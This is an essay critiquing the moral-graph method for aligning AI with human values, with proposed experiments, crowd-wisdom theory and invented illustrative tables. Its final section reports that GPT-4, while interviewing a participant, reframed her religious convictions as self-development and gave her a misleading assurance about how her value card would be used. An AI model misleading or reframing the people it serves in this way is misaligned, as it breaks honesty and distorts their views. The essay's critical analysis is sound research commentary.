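When the paper's announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, appeared on an online forum, one commenter's biggest question was whether the researchers had tried changing the process to see what happened to the results. For the stories, this would be fairly easy. Researchers would randomly assign readers to one of four groups:

- The first reads the usual story, in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity.
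- The second reads an equally well-written story about the reverse move.
- The third reads a neutral description, such as "This person used to rely on routines and now follows their interests", with no feelings or results.
- The fourth sees only the two cards. This is close to the Meaning Alignment Institute's original plan.

In the last two groups, half the readers would judge the move to curiosity and half would judge the move to discipline. Everyone would see the same four possible answers.

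The two kinds of story should be equally long and detailed, and have equally happy endings. Other readers could check that they are equally clear and vivid, but the researchers shouldn't make them equally convincing. If curiosity is wiser, the best story for it may be more convincing than the best story against it, and the experiment is meant to detect that difference. Each direction also needs several stories, in case one is unusually good.

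The table gives five invented results. In each cell, the first number is the percentage who call the move to curiosity a gain in wisdom, and the second is the percentage who say the same of the move to discipline.

| Explanation | Stories | Neutral descriptions | Cards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already agree | 75 / 20 | 74 / 22 | 73 / 21 |
| Reasons help them judge | 75 / 20 | 55 / 35 | 45 / 40 |
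| The story decides | 75 / 73 | 35 / 34 | 33 / 34 |
| People say yes to anything | 75 / 74 | 74 / 72 | 73 / 74 |
| The story has some influence | 75 / 55 | 50 / 35 | 45 / 32 |

As far as we know, the trial collected only the first number in each row, which is 75 in every row. The first two results would support the arrow from discipline to curiosity, and the second would also justify using stories. The third and fourth would undermine the arrow, because in both a majority approves whichever move it reads about. They would also confirm Taylor's worry about equally plausible stories in both directions.

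In the last row, reading a story raises approval of either move by more than 20 points, but people still prefer the move to curiosity by 20 points. With 200 readers per number, the margin of error on that gap would be about nine points, so the gap would probably be real. A developer could reasonably keep the arrow but should judge its strength by the 20-point gap rather than the 75%.

Each number in a row has to come from a separate group of readers, so the full experiment would take 1,200 people. If each person judged three pairs of values, as participants did in the trial, those 1,200 people would be enough to test three arrows. Testing 15 randomly chosen arrows would take 6,000 people, or 2,000 if the researchers used only the two kinds of story.

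If many pairs turned out like the third row, the designers could show every participant both stories and ask when each change would be a gain. Participants might say that curiosity is wiser for someone whose routines have become pointless, and discipline for someone who keeps abandoning projects. The graph could then have an arrow in each direction, each with a more precise context than "when motivation is an issue".

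## Do the votes measure wisdom or popularity?

If experiments showed that the stories hardly sway anyone, readers would be approving the move from discipline to curiosity for their own reasons, which might include liking curiosity.

A critic could argue that the votes measure popularity. The moral graph has an arrow between two values because a majority judged one wiser than the other. Comparing options in pairs and following the majority is an old voting method, which the Marquis de Condorcet championed in 1785. If the question said "nicer" instead of "wiser", the rule for drawing arrows and the PageRank formula would work exactly as before. Unless the word changes how people answer, the moral graph is an opinion poll.

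Votes can measure something other than popularity. When three doctors vote on whether a mole is cancerous, they are giving their opinions about the mole, not saying which diagnosis they would prefer. A laboratory can check their diagnosis, but there is no similar way to check the readers' votes on which value is wiser.

The designers reply that people vote on how two values are related instead of voting for their own. The Meaning Alignment Institute says it uses the question about becoming wiser as a "proxy" for whether one value is more comprehensive than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to Wikipedia, where a large group works on one shared structure, and contrast it with voting. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that good group decisions need more information than people's preferences provide. They think the arrows supply some of that information.

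This reply shows that the question differs from a poll of favourites, but the answers might still be the same. The paper doesn't report asking anyone which of the same two values they preferred. Edelman and colleagues criticise preference rankings because a ranking can record that one group puts free speech above content moderation, but not why. The arrows have the same flaw, because readers saw a reason in the story, but a "yes" doesn't show whether they accepted it or just liked the ending.

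In an online forum discussion of the later paper, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, one contributor had a different worry. The graph seemed to them to map the values people already have, and people may have the wrong values without being able to recognise it. That isn't quite what the graph maps, since an arrow can lead from a common value to a rare one. But people's judgments about values can also be wrong without their recognising it. In 1850, most readers might have sincerely judged that a father who started beating his lazy son had become wiser.

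Another contributor asked how anyone would recognise wrong values, since the critics are people too. A third pointed out that combining people's views won't help if people are bad at perceiving what is good.

The votes could fail to measure wisdom because people vote for the value they like, or because they sincerely judge which value is wiser and get it wrong. Only the first problem would make the label "wiser" meaningless, and it is much easier to test for.

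### The rise of "Informed Autonomy"

The trial's main evidence that the votes don't just measure popularity comes from the abortion question. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to see whether people with relevant experience would gain influence without anyone naming them as experts in advance. They looked at the 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Of the 20 values in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common.

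The researchers then tracked this value's rank as more people took part. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a count of direct votes. If the arrows merely repeated the vote count, the two rankings should have moved together, so the result is evidence against the simplest version of the charge.

The paper's abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but this evidence concerns one value in one scenario. The researchers also chose that value for its frequency, so it was the popular choice among people with experience. Most of the 60 conversations led to the 19 other values, and the paper doesn't report whether those rose or fell.

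Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as "expert" if someone with relevant experience expressed it. If the 85 values were spread evenly over the three questions, about 28 would belong to the abortion question, and 20 of those would be expert values. A winner chosen at random would then be an expert value about seven times out of ten.

It is also unclear what the direct votes measured. The paper describes only one kind of vote for single values, in which participants picked cards they thought "wise to apply" to their question. If the comparison uses these votes, both rankings come from questions about wisdom, and the difference between them doesn't show what people liked. Each card's vote count also depended on how often people saw it. The software took the 12 cards that people had picked at the highest rate when they saw them and the 12 newest, then showed each participant the six of these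 closest to their own value.

PageRank can rank values differently from a simple vote count, whatever question participants are asked. If participants had said which of two values they found more appealing, PageRank would still have ranked values at the end of a chain of arrows above values that many people named. To find out whether the word "wiser" matters, researchers would have to run PageRank on answers to both questions and compare the results.

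A more convincing study would define the experienced group before looking at the results. It would track all 20 of their values, along with the values that only other participants expressed, and compare how far each set rose. It could do the same for the homework question, with people who have raised a ten-year-old as the experienced group.

### Is 89% agreement or acceptance?

The follow-up survey might provide better evidence, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions of the 89% result is right. According to the main text, participants found their own value's position fair, but according to an appendix, people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own.

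The main text's description covers all participants, including those whose own value won and who had little reason to complain, while the appendix's covers only those whose value lost. The main text also describes a comparison with neighbouring values, whereas the winning value in the appendix might be several arrows away.

A participant who values discipline might think discipline's place in the graph is fair just because most people voted that way. An ordinary election can produce this kind of acceptance, so the main text's version can't distinguish wisdom from popularity.

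The appendix's version would be much stronger, because a simple preference for their own value can't explain why people would put a rival value ahead of it. Klingefjord and colleagues rely on this version when they suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI system. The institute has released data on participants' experience, so the exact wording of the survey question might settle which version is right.

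Even then, some participants may have deferred to the majority, because they knew that others had judged the rival value wiser. To test this, researchers could show half the participants the two values without mentioning anyone else's verdict. Deference would explain little of the result if 85% of them still chose the winning value, but a lot if only 50% did.

### Asking three groups

Researchers could test whether the votes measure popularity by giving the same pairs of values and the same stories to three groups of readers. The first group would say whether the narrator became wiser, the second would say which value they prefer, and the third would predict what percentage of readers will answer "wiser". The groups should be separate because someone who has just said they prefer curiosity may also call it wiser for the sake of consistency, or may deliberately keep the two answers separate.

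This would test what psychologists call "discriminant validity", an idea Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. A measure has it if its results differ from those of measures of other things. If a new test of musical ability ranks children exactly as a reading test does, it is probably measuring how well they read the questions. Likewise, if asking which value is wiser gives the same results as asking which one people prefer for every pair of values, the researchers have no evidence that the "wiser" question measures anything beyond preference.

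Small samples could easily make the "wiser" and "prefer" questions look more different than they are. Suppose both measure the same thing, and support for the new value averages 60% across pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 15 readers per pair for each question, the two sets of results would correlate at only about 0.6 because of chance differences between the groups. With 100 readers, the correlation would be about 0.9. Researchers should therefore also split the "wiser" readers into two halves and correlate their results. If the "wiser" and "prefer" results correlate as strongly as the two halves do, the researchers have found no difference between the questions.

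But a close match would not prove the critic right, since people may prefer curiosity because they think it is wiser. The most informative pairs are those where preference and perceived wisdom should differ, such as when people admire one of the values but find it unpleasant to live by.

Some readers may also answer "yes" because they think sensible people are supposed to approve of curiosity, even if they do not especially like it themselves. The third group's predictions would help to identify this. If it happens, "wiser" votes would match the predictions more closely than they match the preferences.

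### Answers that are more popular than expected

Predictions can also show when a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, so on average people predicted more "yes" votes than there were.

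The researchers' "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted, which here was "no". Suppose 60% of readers of a transition story say that the narrator became wiser and 40% say the narrator didn't, but readers predict on average that 75% will say yes. "No" then got 40% of the votes when readers had predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no", against the majority.

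The reasoning behind the rule depends on how votes relate to the truth. Suppose 90% of readers approve of a move if it is a real gain in wisdom and 60% approve if it isn't. Readers know both figures but not which kind of move they are looking at. Before they read the story, they put the odds at four to three in favor of a real gain.

A reader who approves takes their own reaction as evidence and raises the odds to two to one, so they predict that 80% will approve. A reader who disapproves lowers the odds to one to three and predicts 67.5%. If the move isn't a gain, 60% approve and the average prediction is:

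0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67.5% = 75%

If the move is a gain, 90% approve and the average prediction is about 79%. A majority approves whether or not the move is a gain, so the vote alone can't distinguish the two cases. But the share who approve falls below the average prediction only when the move isn't a gain.

The rule has done well on questions with known answers. Prelec and colleagues tested it on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

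The art prices show how a panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its average member. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30% chance of saying it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel said so only 10% of the time. Most professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person who has it. The rule corrected for this by accepting the higher price once about 25% had voted for it.

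Seung told Princeton Engineering that the surprisingly popular rule is elitist because it looks for experts, but democratic because anyone might turn out to be one. Klingefjord and colleagues want the same combination from PageRank. But the surprisingly popular rule achieves it by using an extra question to each voter, and researchers have compared its results with the right answers.

The rule also works for some predictions. In *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, it did better than a majority vote, media experts and a statistical model based on the teams' records, although the researchers call their results exploratory. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* describes tests on football, basketball and US elections. But the rule needs a crowd with a shared bias to correct. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025)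 argues that such biases are much weaker in groups of language models than in groups of people, so the rule might help less if models did the judging.

A participant could cheat by predicting an unrealistically low vote for their favourite answer, so that it looked surprisingly popular. Prelec's 2004 "Bayesian truth serum" discourages this by scoring each person on both their prediction and their answer. Predictions score higher the closer they are to the actual vote. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the example above, each "yes" answer scores log₂(0.60/0.75), or about −0.32, and each "no" answer scores log₂(0.40/0.25), or about +0.68.

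People don't know these scores when they answer, so they do best by being honest. The reader who approves expects 80% to agree but the average prediction to be a little lower, because readers who disapprove will predict less. That reader therefore expects others to underestimate how many people answer "yes". In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of them invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

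The truth serum would be useful if participants were calling curiosity wiser to impress the researchers. But it rewards honest answers about tastes as well as facts, so it will also reward a participant who sincerely uses "wiser" to mean "more appealing".

### Without an answer key

Prelec and colleagues recommend the surprisingly popular rule even for questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. In the blog post *Surprising Popularity*, the economist Robin Hanson says that people could apply the rule to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. They could, but it is much less clear what the result would mean.

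The main difficulty is the assumption that more people approve of a move when it is a real gain. This is plausible for capitals, because more people would say that Philadelphia is the capital if it were. But the critic says that readers approve of curiosity because they like it, and would like it just as much if discipline were wiser. If 75% approve either way, and everyone knows it, the vote will match the prediction and the rule will give no result. The rule therefore can't be used to answer the critic, because it assumes that votes depend on wisdom, which the critic denies.

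A surprise could also come from misjudging how many people hold a view. A comment that a reader reposted under Hanson's article gives the example of asking whether homeopathy cures cancer. Suppose 4% of people say yes. They know they are a minority and predict that 5% will say yes, while everyone else predicts 1%. The average prediction is about 1.2%, which is below the actual 4%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. The same could happen with a story about someone who cuts off their family to join a strict sect, if the sect had a few more sympathisers than most people realised.

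Researchers can look up state capitals to check whether the minority had better information, but they can't look up which value is wiser. A minority that prefers one value may have noticed something that everyone else missed, or it may just be larger than people thought, and the rule gives the same result in both cases.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that, in practice, the truth serum needs many respondents because it compares predictions with actual frequencies. If 75% of all Americans would approve of a story, a group of 15 readers would still produce nine or fewer approvals about 15% of the time, so chance alone could produce a shortfall like the one in the example. With 100 readers, an approval rate of 60% or lower would almost never occur. The paper also notes that the theory assumes respondents start with the same beliefs, but real respondents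 often start with very different ones.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the truth serum to reduce flattery by language models, cites two conditions that, according to Prelec, weaken the incentive to be honest. The first is that people already know how opinion is divided, which could affect the abortion question because newspapers regularly report polls about it. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons. One reader may call the narrator wiser for understanding what achievement was about, and another for finally getting some rest. A reader's answer then reveals less about why others will agree with it.

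Hanson also objects that people paid by such scores earn most by joining the largest group that can settle on the same answer, whether or not it is true. Someone who knew that the official records named the wrong capital would still do best to follow the records. He thinks the method has a good future as a source of "standard safe answers", but that people who want contrarian truths need something closer to a prediction market. Paying people this way for their votes in the moral graph would make the scoring reward popularity again.

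### Evidence that would count

The method's theory predicts when people's answers about which value is "wiser" should differ from their answers about which they "prefer". In an upgrade, people who still like the old value should be able to see that the narrator learned something. In a shift in focus, people may like the new value much better but still deny that the narrator became wiser. The percentages below are invented to illustrate this.

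| Move | Prefer the new value | Prediction for "wiser" | Say "wiser" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | 45 | 55 | 72 |
| Curiosity to a healthy family environment | 70 | 65 | 30 |
| Listing viewpoints to helping the user weigh them | 62 | 64 | 63 |

In the first row, many people who prefer discipline still agree that the narrator became wiser. In the second, most people like the new value but don't consider the change a gain. If people called a value "wiser" just because they liked it, the last column should resemble the first, and if they were repeating the accepted view, it should resemble the middle one. The third row fits every explanation, so a study with only pairs like that couldn't distinguish between them.

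With 100 readers per group, each pair would need 300 answers. Testing 30 pairs would take 9,000 answers, or 3,000 people if each gave three. Researchers should decide in advance which pairs are upgrades and which are shifts in focus, so that they can't sort them afterwards to fit the results.

This pattern would show that people make a separate judgment when they hear the word "wiser", but they could still be judging how thoughtful the narrator sounds. To find out whether the votes carry information about wisdom, researchers would need to compare them with other evidence. They could collect 200 real changes of values and have readers judge them. A year later, they would ask each person whose values changed, and somebody who knows that person well, whether the person still needs the old value and whether the new one has caused problems that the old one prevented.

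They would then compare changes whose new values readers liked equally. Suppose 100 of these changes won a majority for "wiser" and 100 didn't. If 70 of the first group held up after a year and only 50 of the second, the wisdom votes would have helped predict which changes held up, beyond what popularity could. If about 60 held up in each group, the votes would have added nothing. The test can't detect a mistake that the readers, the person and the person's friends all share, so the forum critic would still have reason to worry.

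Researchers could run a rougher check on the trial's published data without recruiting anyone. For each of the 100 arrows, they would compare how often people picked each of its two cards when shown it. If nearly every arrow leads to the more popular card, the comparisons added little to a simple vote. If, say, 30 lead to the less popular card, the comparisons added something, and those 30 would be worth reading closely. Each of the 500 people saw six cards, so each card was shown only about 35 times on average. Some of the 30 would therefore be due to chance, and the check should leave out pairs whose popularity is nearly equal.

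## When is a crowd a better judge than one person?

A reader who sincerely tries to judge which value is wiser can still be wrong. The classic argument for trusting fifteen strangers over one sensible friend is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which shows that, under certain conditions, a majority of mediocre judges is more reliable than any one of them.

The theorem concerns a choice between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every voter votes sincerely and has the same probability *p* of being right, which must be above one half. The votes must also be independent, so that learning that one voter was right tells you nothing about the others. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of

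*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly *k* voters are right, for every *k* greater than half the number of voters. With three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. As the number of such voters grows, this probability approaches 100%. If each voter is right less than half the time, it approaches zero instead.

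*Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) gives the 60% and 51% figures for 11, 101 and 1,001 voters in the table below. The other six figures follow from the formula.

| Each voter is right | 11 voters | 15 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 79% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 51% | 53% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% | 25% | 21% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

In the trial, at most 15 people on average judged each arrow. If 15 people met all the conditions and were each right 60% of the time, about one in five of their majority verdicts would still be wrong. One friend who was right 80% of the time would do slightly better than those 15 people, but worse than 101 people like them.

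### Right about what?

The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes or how they vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that this doesn't require moral realism. If a community has already worked out standards for bringing up children, its members can be right or wrong about whether curiosity meets those standards better than discipline. But if the vote itself makes curiosity wiser, the voters can't be mistaken, and the theorem doesn't apply.

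The political theorists Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann think the theorem could apply to moral questions whether an answer is made correct by moral facts, a community's shared norms, or the values of its majority. Schamberger (2021) argues in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy* that each of these views has problems.

If there are moral facts that hold everywhere, and legislators meet the theorem's conditions, parliaments should mostly reach the same decisions. But some legalise euthanasia while others punish it. Schamberger concludes that legislators are no better than chance at finding moral facts, or that they fail some other condition. Different circumstances might explain some of the disagreement, but he doubts they explain enough. This argument threatens the moral graph less, because each arrow applies only in one context, so two arrows can point in opposite directions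 without contradiction if their contexts really differ.

If correctness depends on shared norms or majority values, Schamberger thinks we can't expect voters to be both competent and sincere. For example, a sergeant who thinks his neighbours have gone soft could vote for curiosity, correctly reporting their norms, or vote for discipline, sincerely expressing his own view. The trial's question, whether the narrator became wiser, seems to call for the sergeant's own opinion.

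Suppose, though, that "wiser" just means what most Americans would call wiser. Then voters only need to be sincere, and the same formula measures how well a small poll predicts a big one. If 60% of Americans would approve of the move to curiosity, a majority of 15 randomly chosen readers would approve of it 79% of the time. That gives no reason to think that either majority has picked the value that is actually wiser.

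"Wiser" could also mean wiser for each voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theorem in which each voter tries to work out what is right for them personally, and the majority vote finds what is right for most of them. An arrow would then mean that most people would gain by moving from discipline to curiosity. This could be useful, but a chatbot advising one parent would also need to know whether that parent was in the majority. The arrow might reverse if more parents of teenagers joined the survey. Readers in the trial were also judging a narrator, so their votes may not show what they would gain from themselves.

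### Are readers better than a coin?

People who do better than chance on average can still form a bad crowd. In an earlier example, each reader called 80% of real gains "wiser", but also 60% of clear losses. If half the stories describe gains, one reader judges 60% of the stories correctly, getting 80% of the gains and 40% of the losses right. A majority of 15 readers also gets about 60% right, but a majority of 101 gets only 51%, because the votes against a bad change almost never add up to a majority in a large crowd, so it calls nearly every change "wiser".

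To do well under majority rule, readers must therefore beat chance on the losses as well as the gains. If they don't, the designers could test readers on clear cases and then require more than a simple majority. Requiring 71 votes out of 101 would make this crowd right more than 98% of the time.

The philosopher David Estlund doubts that we can assume voters beat chance on moral and political questions, but he still thinks the quality of their judgment matters. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he observes that if fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal, though zero, chance of affecting the result. We would never accept this, and one natural explanation is that we expect people's views to be at least somewhat intelligent.

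However, he rejects the jury theorem as a defence of democracy, because people's errors can be systematic. A sexist voter may be wrong about many related questions, and if most voters share the prejudice, a larger electorate is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

Goodin and Spiekermann reply that the standard is very low, because people who know nothing about a question will be right half the time and anyone who knows something relevant should do a little better. This is convincing about ignorant readers, who may guess at random, but not about prejudiced ones. A reader who grew up believing that boys need breaking will favor the wrong answer every time.

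They also hope that giving everyone a vote brings in people with different biases. As Schamberger notes, this helps only if the biases roughly cancel out. In the trial, each story went to people whose values were close to it, so its readers may have had similar biases.

We can learn little about a crowd's competence from its votes alone. Goodin and Estlund point out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, its average competence must be about 0.60 or 0.40, but the split doesn't show which. Similarly, if 80% of a large group call the narrator wiser, the group is either very good or very bad at judging this story. Strong agreement makes a mild bias less likely, but a strong bias could still explain it.

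### Why not ask only the best judges?

Adding people to a group can make its judgment worse. If three experienced parents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Adding two readers who are each right 60% of the time lowers that to 87%. We could give the better judges more weight if we knew how good everyone was, but we usually don't know.

Choosing judges by their qualifications is risky, for a reason Estlund gives when he argues against extra votes for educated people. He accepts that a good education can make people wiser voters. But educated people may also share something that makes them worse voters, such as the biases of a particular class, and this could cancel out the benefit. We could correct the group for race, class and gender, but it might still contain too many people with a bias that nobody has thought of or can measure.

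The same could happen with a panel of experienced parents. Those with time to volunteer might be richer than average, and find it easier to build on a child's interests because they can afford a telescope. Estlund argues that if people could reasonably suspect such a bias, whether or not it exists, it is wrong to rule them based on the panel's supposed wisdom. Values in an AI system are not quite laws, so the objection is weaker if users can easily choose a different system, but much stronger if everyone has to use the same one.

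### When everyone reads the same story

People can reach their decisions separately and still make the same mistakes. In their encyclopedia entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish votes that don't influence one another from votes that are statistically independent. A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes statistically independent, because voters can share causes of error, such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts, or the same hot and noisy room.

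The trial's participants never talked to one another, but the people who judged the same arrow probably all read the same story. They also saw the same two cards and answered the same question at the end of a long online task.

Suppose that four stories in five are helpful and the fifth is misleading. Each reader judges a helpful story correctly 60% of the time and a misleading one 40% of the time, so a single reader is right 56% of the time (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%). The table compares readers who all read the same story with independent readers who are also right 56% of the time.

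| Readers | Independent | Sharing one story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 15 | 68% | 67% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Adding readers cannot raise the second column above 80%, because a large crowd is right in nearly every case where the shared story is helpful and wrong in nearly every case where it is misleading. With 15 readers, sharing a story hardly matters, since random error is still the bigger problem. The shared story becomes the main obstacle only when the designers recruit more readers to improve the graph.

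Writing more stories can raise the ceiling. Suppose GPT-4 writes five for each pair of values, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being misleading, and a very large crowd divides evenly among them. The majority is wrong only if at least three stories mislead, so the ceiling rises to 94%. But if GPT-4 misunderstands what discipline is for, it may make the same mistake in all five, in which case the ceiling stays at 80%. Stories from different authors would help more because they are less likely to share a mistake.

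If we apply the original theorem to one story at a time, the story no longer links readers' errors, so their votes may be close to independent. But the theorem also requires readers to beat chance on that particular story, and some stories will fool most of them. If we apply it to all stories together, readers more plausibly beat chance, but their votes are no longer independent. Dietrich argues that for this reason the theorem's two main conditions are almost never justified together.

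Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest result, that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Their theorem allows some circumstances to mislead voters, provided that helpful circumstances are at least as common as equally misleading ones. For example, circumstances that give each voter a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as those that give each voter a 40% chance. A very large crowd is then almost always right when circumstances help, almost always wrong when they mislead, and right half the time when they do neither. If circumstances help in 70% of cases, mislead in 20% and do neither in 10%, the crowd will be right at most 75% of the time.

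This model suits the moral graph better than Condorcet's does. It implies that the designers have reason to recruit more than 15 readers per arrow, but that beyond a hundred or so they should spend the money on better stories.

### More than two options

List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to votes among several options, where the one with the most votes wins. Voters can be right less than half the time, as long as each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the wisest of three values, a 35% chance of choosing the second and a 25% chance of choosing the third. The wisest value wins outright 41% of the time with 11 voters, 69% with 101 and 97% with 1,001.

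A direct vote would find the wisest value if enough people voted and each was even slightly more likely to choose it than any other. This weakens one argument for the moral graph, Klingefjord and colleagues' worry that direct voting favours average opinion. The graph is more useful when most people would name a popular value themselves but could recognise a wiser one by comparing the two.

List and Goodin also compared several voting rules and found that the choice of rule makes little difference to accuracy when there are more than about 50 voters. They didn't test PageRank, and 15 readers per arrow is well below 50.

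Goodin and Spiekermann think a vote is correct if it picks the best of the options on offer, even if a better option was left out. A crowd of any size could therefore correctly judge curiosity wiser than discipline and still miss a wiser third value that GPT-4 never paired with either.

### Does a diverse group search better?

Another argument for crowds is that people who think differently find better solutions together. Lu Hong and Scott Page made this argument in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), using a model in which positions around a large circle have random values. Each solver can take steps of three lengths, such as 2, 5 and 9, and moves whenever one of them leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, a teammate with different steps may be able to continue. The best individual solvers tend to use similar steps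 and get stuck in the same places, so in the simulations a team of randomly chosen solvers did better on average than a team of the best ones.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the accompanying theorem is close to trivial. It assumes that whenever the team gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver can find a better one. A large enough random team will include all the solvers it needs, while the "best" team consists of copies of one solver. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found that the best solvers can beat a random team when the landscape of solutions is less random, because skill in one part of the landscape then helps in other parts.

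A more basic difficulty with applying Hong and Page's model to moral questions is that its solvers search in different ways but agree about which solutions are better. If a father mainly wants the homework finished and a mother mainly wants their son to enjoy learning, one may see a change as an improvement while the other sees it as a setback, and they could keep undoing each other's changes. The model therefore supports collecting ideas from many kinds of people, as the trial's interviews did, more than it supports having them vote on which idea is wiser.

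### What happens when people see or discuss other answers?

Researchers can easily measure how well a crowd estimates a fact. Francis Galton collected people's guesses of an ox's weight at a fair in 1906 and found that the middle guess was within 0.8% of the truth. Researchers have no comparable way to check answers to moral questions, so experiments can show how a crowd's answers change but not directly whether they get better.

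Seeing one other person's opinion can be enough to shift an evaluation. In *Social Influence Bias*, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) randomly gave some of 101,281 comments on a news website an initial positive vote, which therefore carried no information about a comment's quality. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for those comments, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. If participants in a moral graph could see the running total for each story, the first few votes might have a similar effect, so it makes sense to keep the votes private.

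Discussion can be more useful than collecting separate judgments because people exchange reasons as well as verdicts. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of over a thousand individual answers.

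Navajas and another team then studied moral questions in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019). They asked 3,870 people in two countries to judge how acceptable various controversial actions were and then discuss them in groups of three. Groups were more likely to agree when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and another member was confident in a moderate one. This shows how groups reach agreement, but a confident moderate can be wrong, as moderates were when they favored waiting to abolish slavery.

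Discussion can also push moral judgments in one direction. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami (2022) had people judge dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. People were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule for the greater good in groups than they were alone, either before or afterwards. The researchers suggest that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to break a rule. If so, a group might approve of a change in values partly because nobody has to take full responsibility for the decision.

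A future trial could have readers answer privately, discuss the story in groups of five, and then answer privately again. Their second answers would be less independent. If answers within each group correlated at 0.5, 100 readers would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. To make up for this, discussion would have to raise each reader's chance of being right from 60% to about 67%. Researchers could test this by counting how many more readers reject stories of clear losses after the discussion than before.

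## Do the judgments favour one culture's idea of moral progress?

A larger sample of Americans would still represent only Americans, and the judgments that the designers describe in their reports do seem to lean in one direction. Participants judged curiosity wiser than discipline. On the abortion question, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute, they thought it better to help a confused person engage with their confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They preferred helping a user find mentors or explore the options to giving a bulleted list of viewpoints, and thought it better still to help the user criticise the viewpoints for themselves. Among the religious values, they judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence".

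Most of these moves lead away from rules and authorities and towards a person's own considered judgment. They are only a handful of the graph's 100 arrows, so the pattern may not hold for the rest. Researchers could check by asking people from several countries to label the published cards, then counting how many arrows run in that direction. If the pattern does hold, people outside the United States could fairly question whether the participants had recognised wisdom or just a familiar American story about growing up.

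### What the "Religious Adherence" card left out

The paper prints one full interview, with the woman whose value was "Religious Adherence". She called abortion murder and wrote that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. When GPT-4 asked for a personal story, she first cited the commandment against killing and added that God never exempted babies from it. She later recalled a time at college when she would have had an abortion, and said she had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome. She now tried to think of how others would feel, and believed that the Bible had guidance for almost any circumstance.

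GPT-4 kept rephrasing what she said in terms of self-development. When she said she had matured in her faith, it replied that she seemed to value "the process of maturation and reflection". She had talked only about where the process had led her, not about valuing it. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more aligned with her values.

Under the resulting card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to "their religious beliefs". She objected to extending it beyond Christians, and still said no after GPT-4 told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. GPT-4 then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", a restriction the card doesn't include.

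The assurance was misleading, since the institute wanted one model that would work across cultures. The card also doesn't match her view. She thought Christianity was true, but the card would have each user stay faithful to whatever they already believe. It doesn't mention the baby, whose soul and pain were her main reasons for opposing abortion.

Edelman and colleagues later wrote that people who began with answers like hers found, on reflection, that they cared about trusted mentors and about a user's personal relationship with faith and conscience. Perhaps some did, but this woman didn't. The institute similarly treats "Talk to the local religious leader" as a rule, and suggests that the value behind it may be having wise mentors. A believer might reply that a priest has an authority that other wise mentors lack.

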